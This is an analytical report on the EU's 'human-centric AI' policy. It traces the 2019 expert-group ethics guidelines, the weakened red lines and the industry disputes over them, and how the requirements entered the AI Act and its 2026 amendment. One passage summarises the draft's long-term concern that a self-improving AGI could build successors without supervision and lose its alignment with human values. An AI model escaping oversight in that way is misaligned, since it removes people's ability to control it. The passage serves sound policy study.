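# Human-centric AI: from slogan to standards and obligations

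## What does "human-centric AI" mean, and what would make it concrete?

The European Union (EU) has used the phrase "human-centric AI" to present its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. The phrase refers to AI that serves people and respects human dignity and fundamental rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, applied it to its AI strategy of April 2018, which aimed to spread AI across the economy and prepare for its social effects. Also in 2018, the Commission appointed the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI ("the expert group") to write ethics guidelines. The group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April that year.

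Five years later, the European Union passed a general law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Its stated purposes include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, improving the internal market, and supporting innovation. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added two prohibited practices. It also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by 12 months for products under existing safety law, according to an online legal guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

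Article 1 of the amended Act still uses the phrase "human-centric AI", but whether the phrase obliges anyone to do anything is a separate question. The first step is to establish what the expert group meant by it.

### The expert group's definition

The expert group's guidelines define a human-centric approach in their glossary as one that strives to make human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems. The approach does this by ensuring respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group wrote that these rights all rest on human dignity, and that the human being enjoys a "unique and inalienable moral status". Under its definition, the approach also entails considering the natural environment and other living beings in the human ecosystem, and taking a sustainable course that allows future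 generations to flourish.

Dignity is the core of this. In the body of the guidelines, the group explained it as the respect due to people as moral subjects, rather than as objects for a machine to sort, score or manipulate. Animals have a weaker place. They are owed "consideration" and are included as part of an ecosystem that the group called human, which leaves open whether an animal counts for its own sake or only because people depend on its surroundings. Future generations are more central, since they will be people too. The guidelines reflect both points in one of their seven requirements, that AI systems should benefit all human beings, "including future generations", and should take into account the environment and other living beings. "Human-centric" therefore covers more than the user's own good, but it does not mean equal concern for all sentient life.

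The definition covers the whole life of an AI system without specifying who must act at any stage. Legislators did not fix this later. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 3 defines some 70 terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not "human-centric".

Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch, in DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, concluded that the approach still lacks the groundwork for a definition, although many governance frameworks around the world claim it as their foundation. They tried to supply some of that groundwork by sorting the EU's uses of the term into law, ethics, direction and history. Their entry for ethics refers to the seven requirements and the Charter, and their entry for law is the AI Act itself. If "human-centric"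 in law simply means the AI Act, then calling the Act human-centric adds nothing to what a company can learn about its duties from the articles.

### Human-centred design, and the phrase outside the EU

Engineers use a similar term, "human-centred design", with a different meaning. It is a way of building interactive systems around the people who use them. The reference text is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), which the International Organization for Standardization reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The method's goal is usability, the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals in a specified setting with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Designers study the users and their tasks, involve them throughout development, test designs with them and revise. The method applies to systems as different as vending machines and banking systems.

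The two ideas overlap. The ISO standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because design also affects people who never touch the system, though it acknowledges that in practice many treat the words as synonyms. And a person can hardly supervise an AI system through an interface they don't understand. But software that ranks job applicants could be quick, clear and pleasant for recruiters and still push down the applications of older candidates. It would then be usable but could fail the expert group's definition, which rests on the rights of the applicants. The ISO standard also leaves health and safety largely aside. It is more concrete than the EU phrase in one respect, because it comes with a checklist that organisations can use to support a claim of conformance.

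Governments outside the EU took up the political phrase early. Japan established its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, with seven principles and three basic values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability), according to Global NAPs' *Japan*. Under the human-centric principle, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI wrote that AI must not infringe fundamental human rights and that people must decide for themselves how to use it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, called for a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" in the preamble to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its members adopted the text on 22 May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later, according to the OECD. The EU and the United States later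 declared the same aim in a joint list of AI terms hosted by NIST, the US standards agency. Agreement came easily in part because governments took on few obligations. The OECD text has no compliance mechanism of its own, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, so its effect on companies depends on what each government does with it.

### Who is who under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties according to role. For example, a developer might train a large language model, a software company might build it into a tool for ranking job applicants and sell the tool under its own name, and a recruitment agency might use the tool.

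The developer has made a general-purpose AI model, which can competently do many different tasks and which others can build into many systems. The software company is the provider of the ranking tool. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The developer is also a provider, but of the model. The recruitment agency is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The tool judges the applicants, who are neither providers nor deployers.

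The ranking tool is also a high-risk system. An AI system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as risky, as it does with hiring, or if the system is part of a product, such as certain machines, that already needs an outside check under safety law. The classification depends more on the use than on the technology, so the same language model inside a spelling checker would not make the checker high-risk. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. Ranking applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling, so the ranking tool can't be exempt.

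Before selling the tool, the software company needs a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

The Act also does not define "AI agent" or "catastrophic risk". An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with outside tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, without approval for each step. The Act's definition of an AI system does allow for "varying levels of autonomy", which the European Union explains as some independence from human involvement. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The Act uses a broader term, systemic risk, for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable general-purpose models. This covers damage to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as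 a whole, so it includes harm that falls far short of a catastrophe.

### From principle to company policy

Several kinds of text lie between an ethical principle and a working AI system, and some are more binding than others. The 2019 guidelines, for example, include human oversight in the first of their seven requirements, and the expert group mentioned several arrangements for it, from a person who takes part in the system's decisions to a person with overall command. The guidelines are voluntary, but the European Commission states that the seven requirements guided its later legislation.

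The AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop. Because the Act is an EU regulation, its articles and annexes bind companies directly in every member state, and authorities can punish breaches. The recitals, numbered paragraphs before the first article that explain the legislators' reasons, can help a court interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Even a binding article can require little. Since the 2026 amendment, providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but the same article, in the text from Osborne Clarke, exempts them from guaranteeing any specific level of it.

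A law can require oversight without specifying what the screen should show or what must happen when someone presses stop. Technical standards are meant to settle such details. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to show how companies can meet a legal requirement. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for drafting the standards for the AI Act. Following them is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way. But providers have a strong reason to follow a standard once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, because doing so gives them a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then start from the assumption that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

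Assessments vary more in how binding they are. A provider must complete the conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. The expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, from July 2020, is a voluntary self-assessment checklist for developers. An audit that a company commissions voluntarily is only as binding as the company chooses to make it.

Company policies bind the company that writes them, which can usually rewrite them. They gain force outside the company when a contract incorporates them or an authority relies on them. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but providers of general-purpose models that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

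### Five questions for a duty

The kind of text therefore does not settle whether a duty is concrete. A better test is to ask five things of it:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. What record proves that they did it?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows if they fail?

Each question removes a way to evade a duty. If a text doesn't say who is responsible, the software company and the recruitment agency can blame each other. If it doesn't say what they must do, nobody can tell whether they have complied. Inspectors usually arrive after the event, so they need a record, but a record changes little if no one reads it. A company under pressure may well skip a duty if there is no penalty for doing so.

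Recital 6 of the AI Act contains the sentence "AI should be a human-centric technology." The next sentence describes AI as a tool to serve people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. The European Commission had already described AI in much the same way in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), a policy paper on building trust in human-centric AI. Five years later, the Act included the idea in its preamble without making it more precise.

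Article 5(3), by contrast, concerns police use of live remote biometric identification, which means identifying people in public places by their faces or other bodily features while they are there. The Act forbids this except for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person, and each permitted use needs authorisation in advance.

| Question | Recital 6: AI should be human-centric | Article 5(3): live biometric identification by police |
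|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | No one in particular | The law enforcement authority that wants to use the system |
| What must they do? | Make AI serve people and increase well-being, with no threshold | Obtain authorisation for each use; in an urgent case, request it within 24 hours at the latest |
| What record proves it? | None | The reasoned request and the decision on it |
| Who checks? | No one | A court, or an independent administrative authority with binding powers |
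| What follows from failure? | Nothing | If the authority refuses an urgent request, the police must stop at once and delete all data and results |

Article 5(3) doesn't use the phrase "human-centric", but it protects people from a machine's judgment far more tangibly than the recital does. It also bars any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output. It only partly answers the fifth question, because it requires deletion when a court rejects an urgent request but sets no sanction for a police force that never makes one. Any sanction for that would have to come from the Act's general penalty rules or national law.

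Recital 6 was never meant to work as a duty, and vague language can be useful. Courts have turned general terms such as "good faith" into workable rules over many years of cases, and a broad aim can cover technologies that the drafters did not foresee. The five questions test whether anyone can enforce a duty, but a precise, enforceable duty may still protect nobody. For example, a duty to file a pointless form could satisfy all five.

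Many duties fall between these two examples. Under Article 6(4), a provider that believes its system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed, must document that assessment before the sale and register the system. It is clear who must act, what they must do and what record they must keep. The check is weaker, because the provider hands over the documentation only if a national authority asks for it, and Article 6(4) itself sets no penalty for a wrong assessment.

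## What did the EU's expert guidelines ask for, and what was left out?

In its April 2019 guidelines, the expert group tried to turn the phrase "human-centric AI" into instructions for people who build and use AI. The group worked on the text for about nine months and released a full draft in December 2018, so readers can compare it with the final version. The reasons for the changes are harder to establish because much of the public account comes from members who lost the argument.

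### Four principles and seven requirements

The guidelines start from four principles. As Hegemann (2019) summarised them for German readers in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, AI should respect human autonomy, avoid harm to society, be fair and remain explainable. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's earlier *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had five principles, which the group took from a research project called AI4People. The philosopher Luciano Floridi was first author of the project's paper, and the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum was a co-author. Both were members of the expert group. The final version dropped beneficence, or "do good". The public probably lost little protection, since the draft counted "wealth maximization" among the ways of doing good.

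In the draft, the group used informed consent as an example of how it got from rights to practice. Human dignity is a fundamental right. Because people have inherent worth, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. They need information to make those choices, so an organisation should obtain their informed consent. The group then translated its principles into requirements for AI systems, ten in the draft and seven in the final guidelines. The table matches the two lists by heading. Its examples come from the draft, except the one for well-being, which comes from the final guidelines.

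| Requirement in 2019 | Headings in the 2018 draft | Example of what the group wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight; human autonomy | Staff may depart from the system's recommendation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | A fallback plan, such as asking a human operator before continuing |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; data governance | A record of the data fed to the system |
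| Transparency | Transparency | Openness about data sources and development choices |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Design for all; non-discrimination | A search for bias in the data during development |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Attention to future generations, the environment and other living beings |
| Accountability | Accountability | Money for a wrongly refused medical claim; an explanation and apology for discrimination |

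Societal and environmental well-being is the only new heading. The group also added the environment and future generations to its definition of human-centric AI, which in the draft glossary had mentioned human values and the well-being of citizens.

The group found explainability technically difficult. The final guidelines call for an explanation when an AI system has a decisive influence on someone's life, but Klöver and Fanta pointed out in *No red lines* that researchers were still looking for an acceptable way to provide one. In the draft, the group called explaining neural networks an "open challenge". It recommended traceability, a record of how a system reached its decision, but acknowledged that such a record can't always show why. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, wrote in slides for the European Parliament in March 2019 that the group had glossed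 over explicability with words like "traceability" and "auditability" (Metzinger 2019).

### The assessment list

The guidelines end with a list of questions for the people responsible for an AI system. The draft list began with "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" and also included "Is an (external) auditing of the AI system foreseen?" Hegemann picked out questions from the April 2019 version about whether developers had checked how the system reacts in unexpected situations, whether they had taken steps to keep people from relying on it too much at work, and whether their data contained personal information.

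The software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants would have to do some work to answer these questions. Its engineers could run the tool on unusual applications, such as those from people with long career breaks or foreign degrees, and record where it ranked them. To check for over-reliance, the company would have to watch recruiters use the tool and perhaps count how often they overrode its ranking. Someone would have to go through the training data and write down what it contained. The company might be able to answer the accountability question with just a name, but it would have to agree on that name before anything went wrong. It could answer "no" to the question about an outside audit and carry on.

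The group then began piloting the list on 26 June 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The feedback included fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and answers to two public questionnaires, DataEthics.eu reported. On 17 July 2020 the group published the revised list, known as ALTAI, as a document and a web tool. The web version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the seven requirements as its headings and is also meant for organisations that buy AI systems.

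ALTAI is voluntary. A company that fills it in has a record of its own answers, but nobody has to check them, and a bad answer has no consequences. Inside Global Tech (2020) noted that organisations could add or ignore items as they saw fit. ALTAI also had no self-certification scheme or other formal way for companies to signal that they followed it. In the December 2018 draft, the group had promised a mechanism for organisations to formally endorse the guidelines.

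### Red lines and critical concerns

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list.

The published draft covers these uses in a section headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", which does not call them red lines. According to a note at the top of the section, members did not agree on how far the uses raised concerns. The softer wording was therefore in place by 18 December 2018, before the public consultation and the final round of negotiations. The next table compares the draft with the red lines as Klöver and Fanta and Hegemann described them.

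| Use of AI | Proposed red line | Treatment in the December 2018 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people automatically | Neither public nor private bodies should do it | Strong concerns unless existing law or core values clearly justify it |
| Scoring citizens | States should not do it | A danger to freedom and autonomy, especially if disproportionate; limited scoring needs transparency and ideally an opt-out |
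| AI that poses as a person | No AI systems in disguise | Developers and deployers should ensure that people know, or can find out, that they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | No research on them, and no machine decisions to kill | Fundamental ethical concerns, but a possible reduction in collateral damage |
| Artificial consciousness | Nobody should create it | A speculative long-term concern that deserves study |

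Parts of the draft were firm. In the chapter on rights, the group wrote that governments should never subject citizens to "systematic scoring", which amounts to a red line, though the group did not call it one. It also backed the European Parliament's call for a binding common position on weapons.

The change of label affects who decides whether a use is acceptable. A red line rules out the use. If the use is only a concern, voluntary guidelines let the organisation that wants the system weigh that concern against the expected benefits. Klöver and Fanta reported that the final text refers to "concerns" and "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh and document. According to Hegemann, some of the original points survived in weaker form but became very vague without the label. Metzinger objected that in some situations "no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available".

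There was a reasonable case for weighing at least some uses instead of banning them outright. According to the draft, automatic identification can help detect fraud and terrorist financing, and an absolute ban would have stopped those uses too. Legislators later returned to bans for some of these uses, with exceptions.

Metzinger and Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, blamed industry for the loss of the red lines. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that many industry representatives had pushed to erase the term from the whole document. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby association DigitalEurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

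The group's composition makes these accounts plausible. Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society among the group's 52, and only four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta also counted four experts in ethics, but they put industry representatives at 26, half the group, because they included lobby associations. Metzinger must have counted the three extra people under academia or civil society. Klöver and Fanta added that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by DigitalEurope, and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

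Two members from different kinds of organisation reported pressure from industry, so it is fairly well attested, but it may not be the whole explanation. Companies held fewer than half the seats, and Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for one. However, the timetable in Metzinger's slides set consensus as the aim, and a determined minority can block a consensus. The group also had less than seven weeks between the end of the consultation on 1 February 2019 and delivery of the text on 20 March, and the European Commission says the draft had drawn more than 500 comments.

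In *Geist aus der Flasche*, a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger recalled that many members wanted restrictions on autonomous weapons, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He nevertheless said that the arms lobby had kept these weapons out of the Commission's later draft law, though he offered no document to support this.

### The section on long-term risks

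The draft's list of concerns ended with a short subsection on the more distant future. The High-Level Expert Group on AI gave three examples of what might go wrong, and explained them in footnotes:

- **Artificial consciousness.** Machines with subjective experience could suffer, potentially in large numbers, and people might have to grant them rights.
- **Artificial moral agents.** If machines reached moral judgments and acted on them independently, it would be harder to keep responsibility in human hands.
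- **Self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI).** A general system that built more powerful successors without supervision might lose its alignment with human values. This could happen even if its designers had implemented those values carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the process.

The group wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful. It asked only that people keep the risks under consideration and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them, and it added in a footnote that research on self-improving AGI should meet safety conditions. Even so, a note above the text describes it as "highly controversial" within the group. Inside Privacy, which summarised the draft for legal readers, listed the other four concerns and omitted this one.

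Klöver and Fanta report that the section had disappeared by April 2019 and that only a footnote still hinted at these risks. According to the footnote, some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic.

Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but argued that nobody should ignore them. The disagreement was partly about whether official guidelines should cover dangers that seem remote. A sceptic could reasonably have worried that speculation about conscious machines would draw attention away from biased hiring software, which already existed. The draft's description of the technology is now badly out of date. The group wrote that all AI was still "domain-specific", meaning each system could work only in a narrow field, but by 2024 the AI Act included separate rules for general-purpose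 AI models.

Klöver and Fanta reported that Dignum and Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. They named no source for this and included no response from Dignum or Floridi. If the report is accurate, this deletion does not fit the story of industry against ethics very well, because Floridi and Dignum had helped develop the principles the draft was based on. Klöver and Fanta noted that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, but that doesn't establish why he objected.

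The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who was outside the group, confirmed part of Metzinger's account in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The two had worked together on text for the guidelines late in the process, but it was rejected. Haggstrom did not say who rejected it, but he shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

### The charge of ethics washing

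Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He made the charge in an opinion piece, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, where he also called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy, and argued that reliable AI would make a dishonest company better at behaving badly. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he extended the criticism to universities, warning that technology firms funded academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action.

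Part of the charge is that ethics served as decoration for an investment strategy. The Commission and the expert group were open about the commercial purpose. The draft describes ethics as a way to develop "a unique brand of AI", and according to Hegemann, Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, told reporters that Europe stood for a brand called trust. But guidelines can help to sell products and still be useful. Klöver and Fanta, who were harsh about the lobbying, found the text "remarkably concrete" in its details. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had overall welcomed the guidelines' practical nature, though this was the Commission's own summary of feedback on work it had ordered. Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

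It is harder to judge whether the debate delayed regulation. The best evidence that it did comes from Klöver and Fanta, who reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. They thought the pause suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The draft's statement that the guidelines neither replace regulation nor aim to deter it is weak evidence against delay, because a group engaged in ethics washing could have written the same thing. Stronger evidence is that the group went on to publish policy recommendations in June 2019. The European Commission counted 33 of them, and Agence Europe reported that they called for risk-based governance and a review of existing EU laws. The guidelines fed into later legislation rather than preventing it, although the EU might have started on a law sooner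 without them.

Metzinger wanted binding rules and a debate led by universities rather than companies. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the planned investment on a European ethics hub and a university network. He had a stake in this, as a philosophy professor who represented some 800 European universities in the group. In Forschung & Lehre, he granted that industry had one good argument against high ethical standards, which was that research and investors would move to countries with lower ones. He still thought Europe had the right idea, because trustworthy technology could be its selling point.

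In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper with its plans for AI regulation. Metzinger and another member of the expert group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, responded in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Their complaint somewhat weakens the idea that the ethics debate was delaying the law, since by then the Commission was moving ahead without the experts. They most liked the white paper's plan for conformity assessments before AI products reach the European market, but objected to limiting these to high-risk sectors, because harmful uses could easily occur elsewhere.

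## Which parts of the guidelines became law in the AI Act?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal kept the white paper's plan to reserve the heaviest duties for high-risk AI, but judged risk mainly by how a system is used rather than by sector. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 and reached a deal on 9 December with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

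Six of the expert group's seven requirements became binding in the AI Act, at least in part. Legislators left the seventh, societal and environmental well-being, almost entirely to voluntary codes. The expert group had addressed its requirements to everyone who builds or uses AI, but most of the binding versions apply only to high-risk systems.

### Where each requirement went

The Act has 113 articles in 13 chapters. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. Article 5 bans some practices. Chapter III sets out the duties for high-risk systems, and Article 50 requires openness about chatbots and AI-generated content. Systems with minimal or no risk, which might include a streaming service's film recommendations, face almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models have their own chapter.

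| Requirement in 2019 | Binding articles | Voluntary or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 for high-risk systems; bans on harmful manipulation in Article 5 | Oversight of other systems: recital 27 and voluntary codes |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 for high-risk systems | Other systems: recital 27 and voluntary codes |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 for high-risk systems; separate EU data protection law for all systems | Data quality in other systems: recital 27 and voluntary codes |
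| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 for high-risk systems; Article 50 for chatbots and AI-generated content; Article 86 on explaining decisions | Explanations of most other systems: recital 27 and voluntary codes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 on bias and Article 16 on accessibility, both for high-risk systems | Diverse design teams: voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost nothing, apart from reports of serious environmental harm caused by high-risk systems | Recital 27 and voluntary codes |
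| Accountability | Articles 17 and 18 for high-risk systems; fines under Article 99 | Compensation and apologies: nothing in the Act |

The AI Act's preamble refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. *Recital 7*, as published by the European Commission, says the rules for high-risk systems should take them into account. *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It says designers should apply them "when possible" and encourages companies, academics and standards bodies to draw on them for voluntary best practices. A recital can't create duties, so the seven requirements bind companies only where an article repeats them.

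### What providers of high-risk systems must do

Many sentences in Articles 9 to 15 set a requirement without naming who must meet it, such as that a risk management system "shall be established". Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting all of these requirements. For the tool that ranks job applicants, the provider is the software company that sells it.

Under Article 9, the company has to manage the tool's risks throughout its life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, act on them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. The article allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who decides this or set a limit on the remaining risk.

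Article 10 requires the company's data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. If hardly any applicants over 55 appear in its training data, it has to identify the gap and work out how to address it.

Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date, and Article 18 requires it to keep the file for ten years. Article 12 requires the company to build the tool to log events automatically. Article 13 requires it to give the recruitment agency instructions, including the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The rejected applicant does not receive these instructions, but Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions with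 legal or similarly significant effects to ask the deployer for an explanation of the system's role. This comes close to the explanation that the expert group wanted when AI has a decisive influence on someone's life.

Article 15 requires the company to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 17 requires it to run a quality management system with written procedures for testing, data and incident reports. This system must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Answering the expert group's question about who is accountable if things go wrong was voluntary, but a company that doesn't comply with Article 17 could be fined.

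These articles meet most of the five tests for a concrete duty. They identify the provider as the responsible party, require records and let authorities inspect them. Providers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The articles are weakest on what the provider must achieve, because terms such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently representative" are imprecise. Legislators expected technical standards to fill in the detail.

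### Well-being and the voluntary codes

Even the non-binding Recital 27 drops the expert group's references to future generations and other living beings, though it keeps "all human beings", sustainability, an environmentally friendly approach and democracy.

Article 1 includes environmental protection in the Act's purpose, and providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to the environment. But the risk management process in Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the software company could comply with it without finding out how much electricity its ranking tool uses.

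Article 95 covers most of the rest by requiring the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct. These codes can apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to other systems. They can also cover elements of the 2019 guidelines, energy-efficient programming, diverse development teams and the protection of vulnerable people. Companies or their trade associations can write the codes, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. *Recital 165* of the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, records legislators' hope that providers of lower-risk systems would adopt such codes and that more people would then use ethical and trustworthy AI.

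Article 95 therefore places a duty only on the officials who must encourage voluntary codes. A company that never joins a code breaks no rule. Leaving societal well-being to voluntary codes can reasonably be defended, since an inspector could hardly test whether a hiring tool is good for democracy. Doing the same for the environment is harder to defend because companies can measure energy use. Article 40 requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy that high-risk systems consume, but no article sets a limit on it.

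### What "human-centric" does in the Act

Article 1 uses "human-centric" only in stating the Act's purposes, one of which is to promote the uptake of human-centric AI. It does not require any particular system to be human-centric.

The term "human-centric" can still affect the outcome of a case, although it can't create a duty that the rest of the Act leaves out. EU courts read a provision in the light of its context and purpose, so a judge choosing between two plausible readings of an unclear article could prefer the one that better protects people. The judge would also have to consider the internal market and innovation, which Article 1 lists among the same purposes.

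Parliament tried to give the phrase "human-centric" a larger role. Its June 2023 position added an Article 4a with six general principles for all AI systems and for foundation models, its term at the time for large models that others build on. Everyone covered by the Act would have had to make their best efforts to follow these principles in support of a "human-centric European approach". The principles matched the expert group's requirements, except that they left out accountability.

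The proposal was weaker than it sounds. Providers of high-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the ordinary high-risk requirements. For other systems, the article referred to transparency rules, standards and codes of conduct, and ruled out new obligations. A company with a low-risk system would have had a general duty to try to follow the principles, but no specific task to carry out, record to keep or test to pass. Still, a principle in an article would have been easier to rely on in court than one in the preamble.

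In the final negotiations, legislators moved the principles to recital 27 and called them non-binding. The definitions there follow Parliament's wording closely. Like Parliament's text, the recital doesn't define accountability, though it lists it as the seventh principle. The article number 4a was unused until 2026, when legislators used it for a rule about processing sensitive personal data to detect bias.

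### The red lines that came back

Article 5 restored some of the red lines that the expert group had removed. The next table compares Metzinger and Bergmann's five proposals with the Act.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act | What the Act still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic identification of people | Ban on live remote biometric identification by police in public places; ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping | Authorised police use for three purposes; identification from recorded footage, as a high-risk use |
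| No scoring of citizens by states | Ban on social scoring by anyone, including companies | Scores that lead to neither unrelated nor disproportionate disadvantages |
| No AI in disguise | No ban, but a duty under Article 50 to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | AI that imitates people, if the provider meets this duty |
| No autonomous weapons | Nothing, because Article 2 excludes systems used only for military purposes | All of them, as far as the Act is concerned |
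| No artificial consciousness | Nothing | Research and development |

The police may use live identification for three narrow purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The third is to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Member states decide whether to allow any of these uses, and they can set stricter rules.

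The scoring ban is wider than Metzinger and Bergmann's red line in one respect, because theirs was aimed at states and the ban also covers private companies. Legislators added companies to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had covered only public authorities. But the ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. A bank that rates borrowers on their repayment history would normally stay within the law.

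Article 5 also bans several practices outside those five proposals:

- AI that uses manipulation, or exploits people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- Predictions that someone will commit a crime, if they rest only on profiling or personality traits. Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.
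- Emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- The use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits. There is an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

Metzinger had objected to weighing harms against benefits at all. Article 5 only partly meets his objection, because most of its bans still contain a trade-off. The 2019 guidelines left the weighing to the organisation that wanted the system, whereas legislators did much of it in advance when they wrote Article 5. A court or independent authority decides on each police request for live identification.

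Legislators added two bans in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for lawful work such as criminal investigations. The Commission lists nine prohibited practices because it counts the two additions as one.

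Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the law by selling a system designed to make such material, often called a "nudification" app. It also breaks the law if its general image generator can predictably and repeatedly produce the material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Legislators justified the bans partly on the grounds of the victims' human dignity, which was also central to the expert group's definition of human-centric AI.

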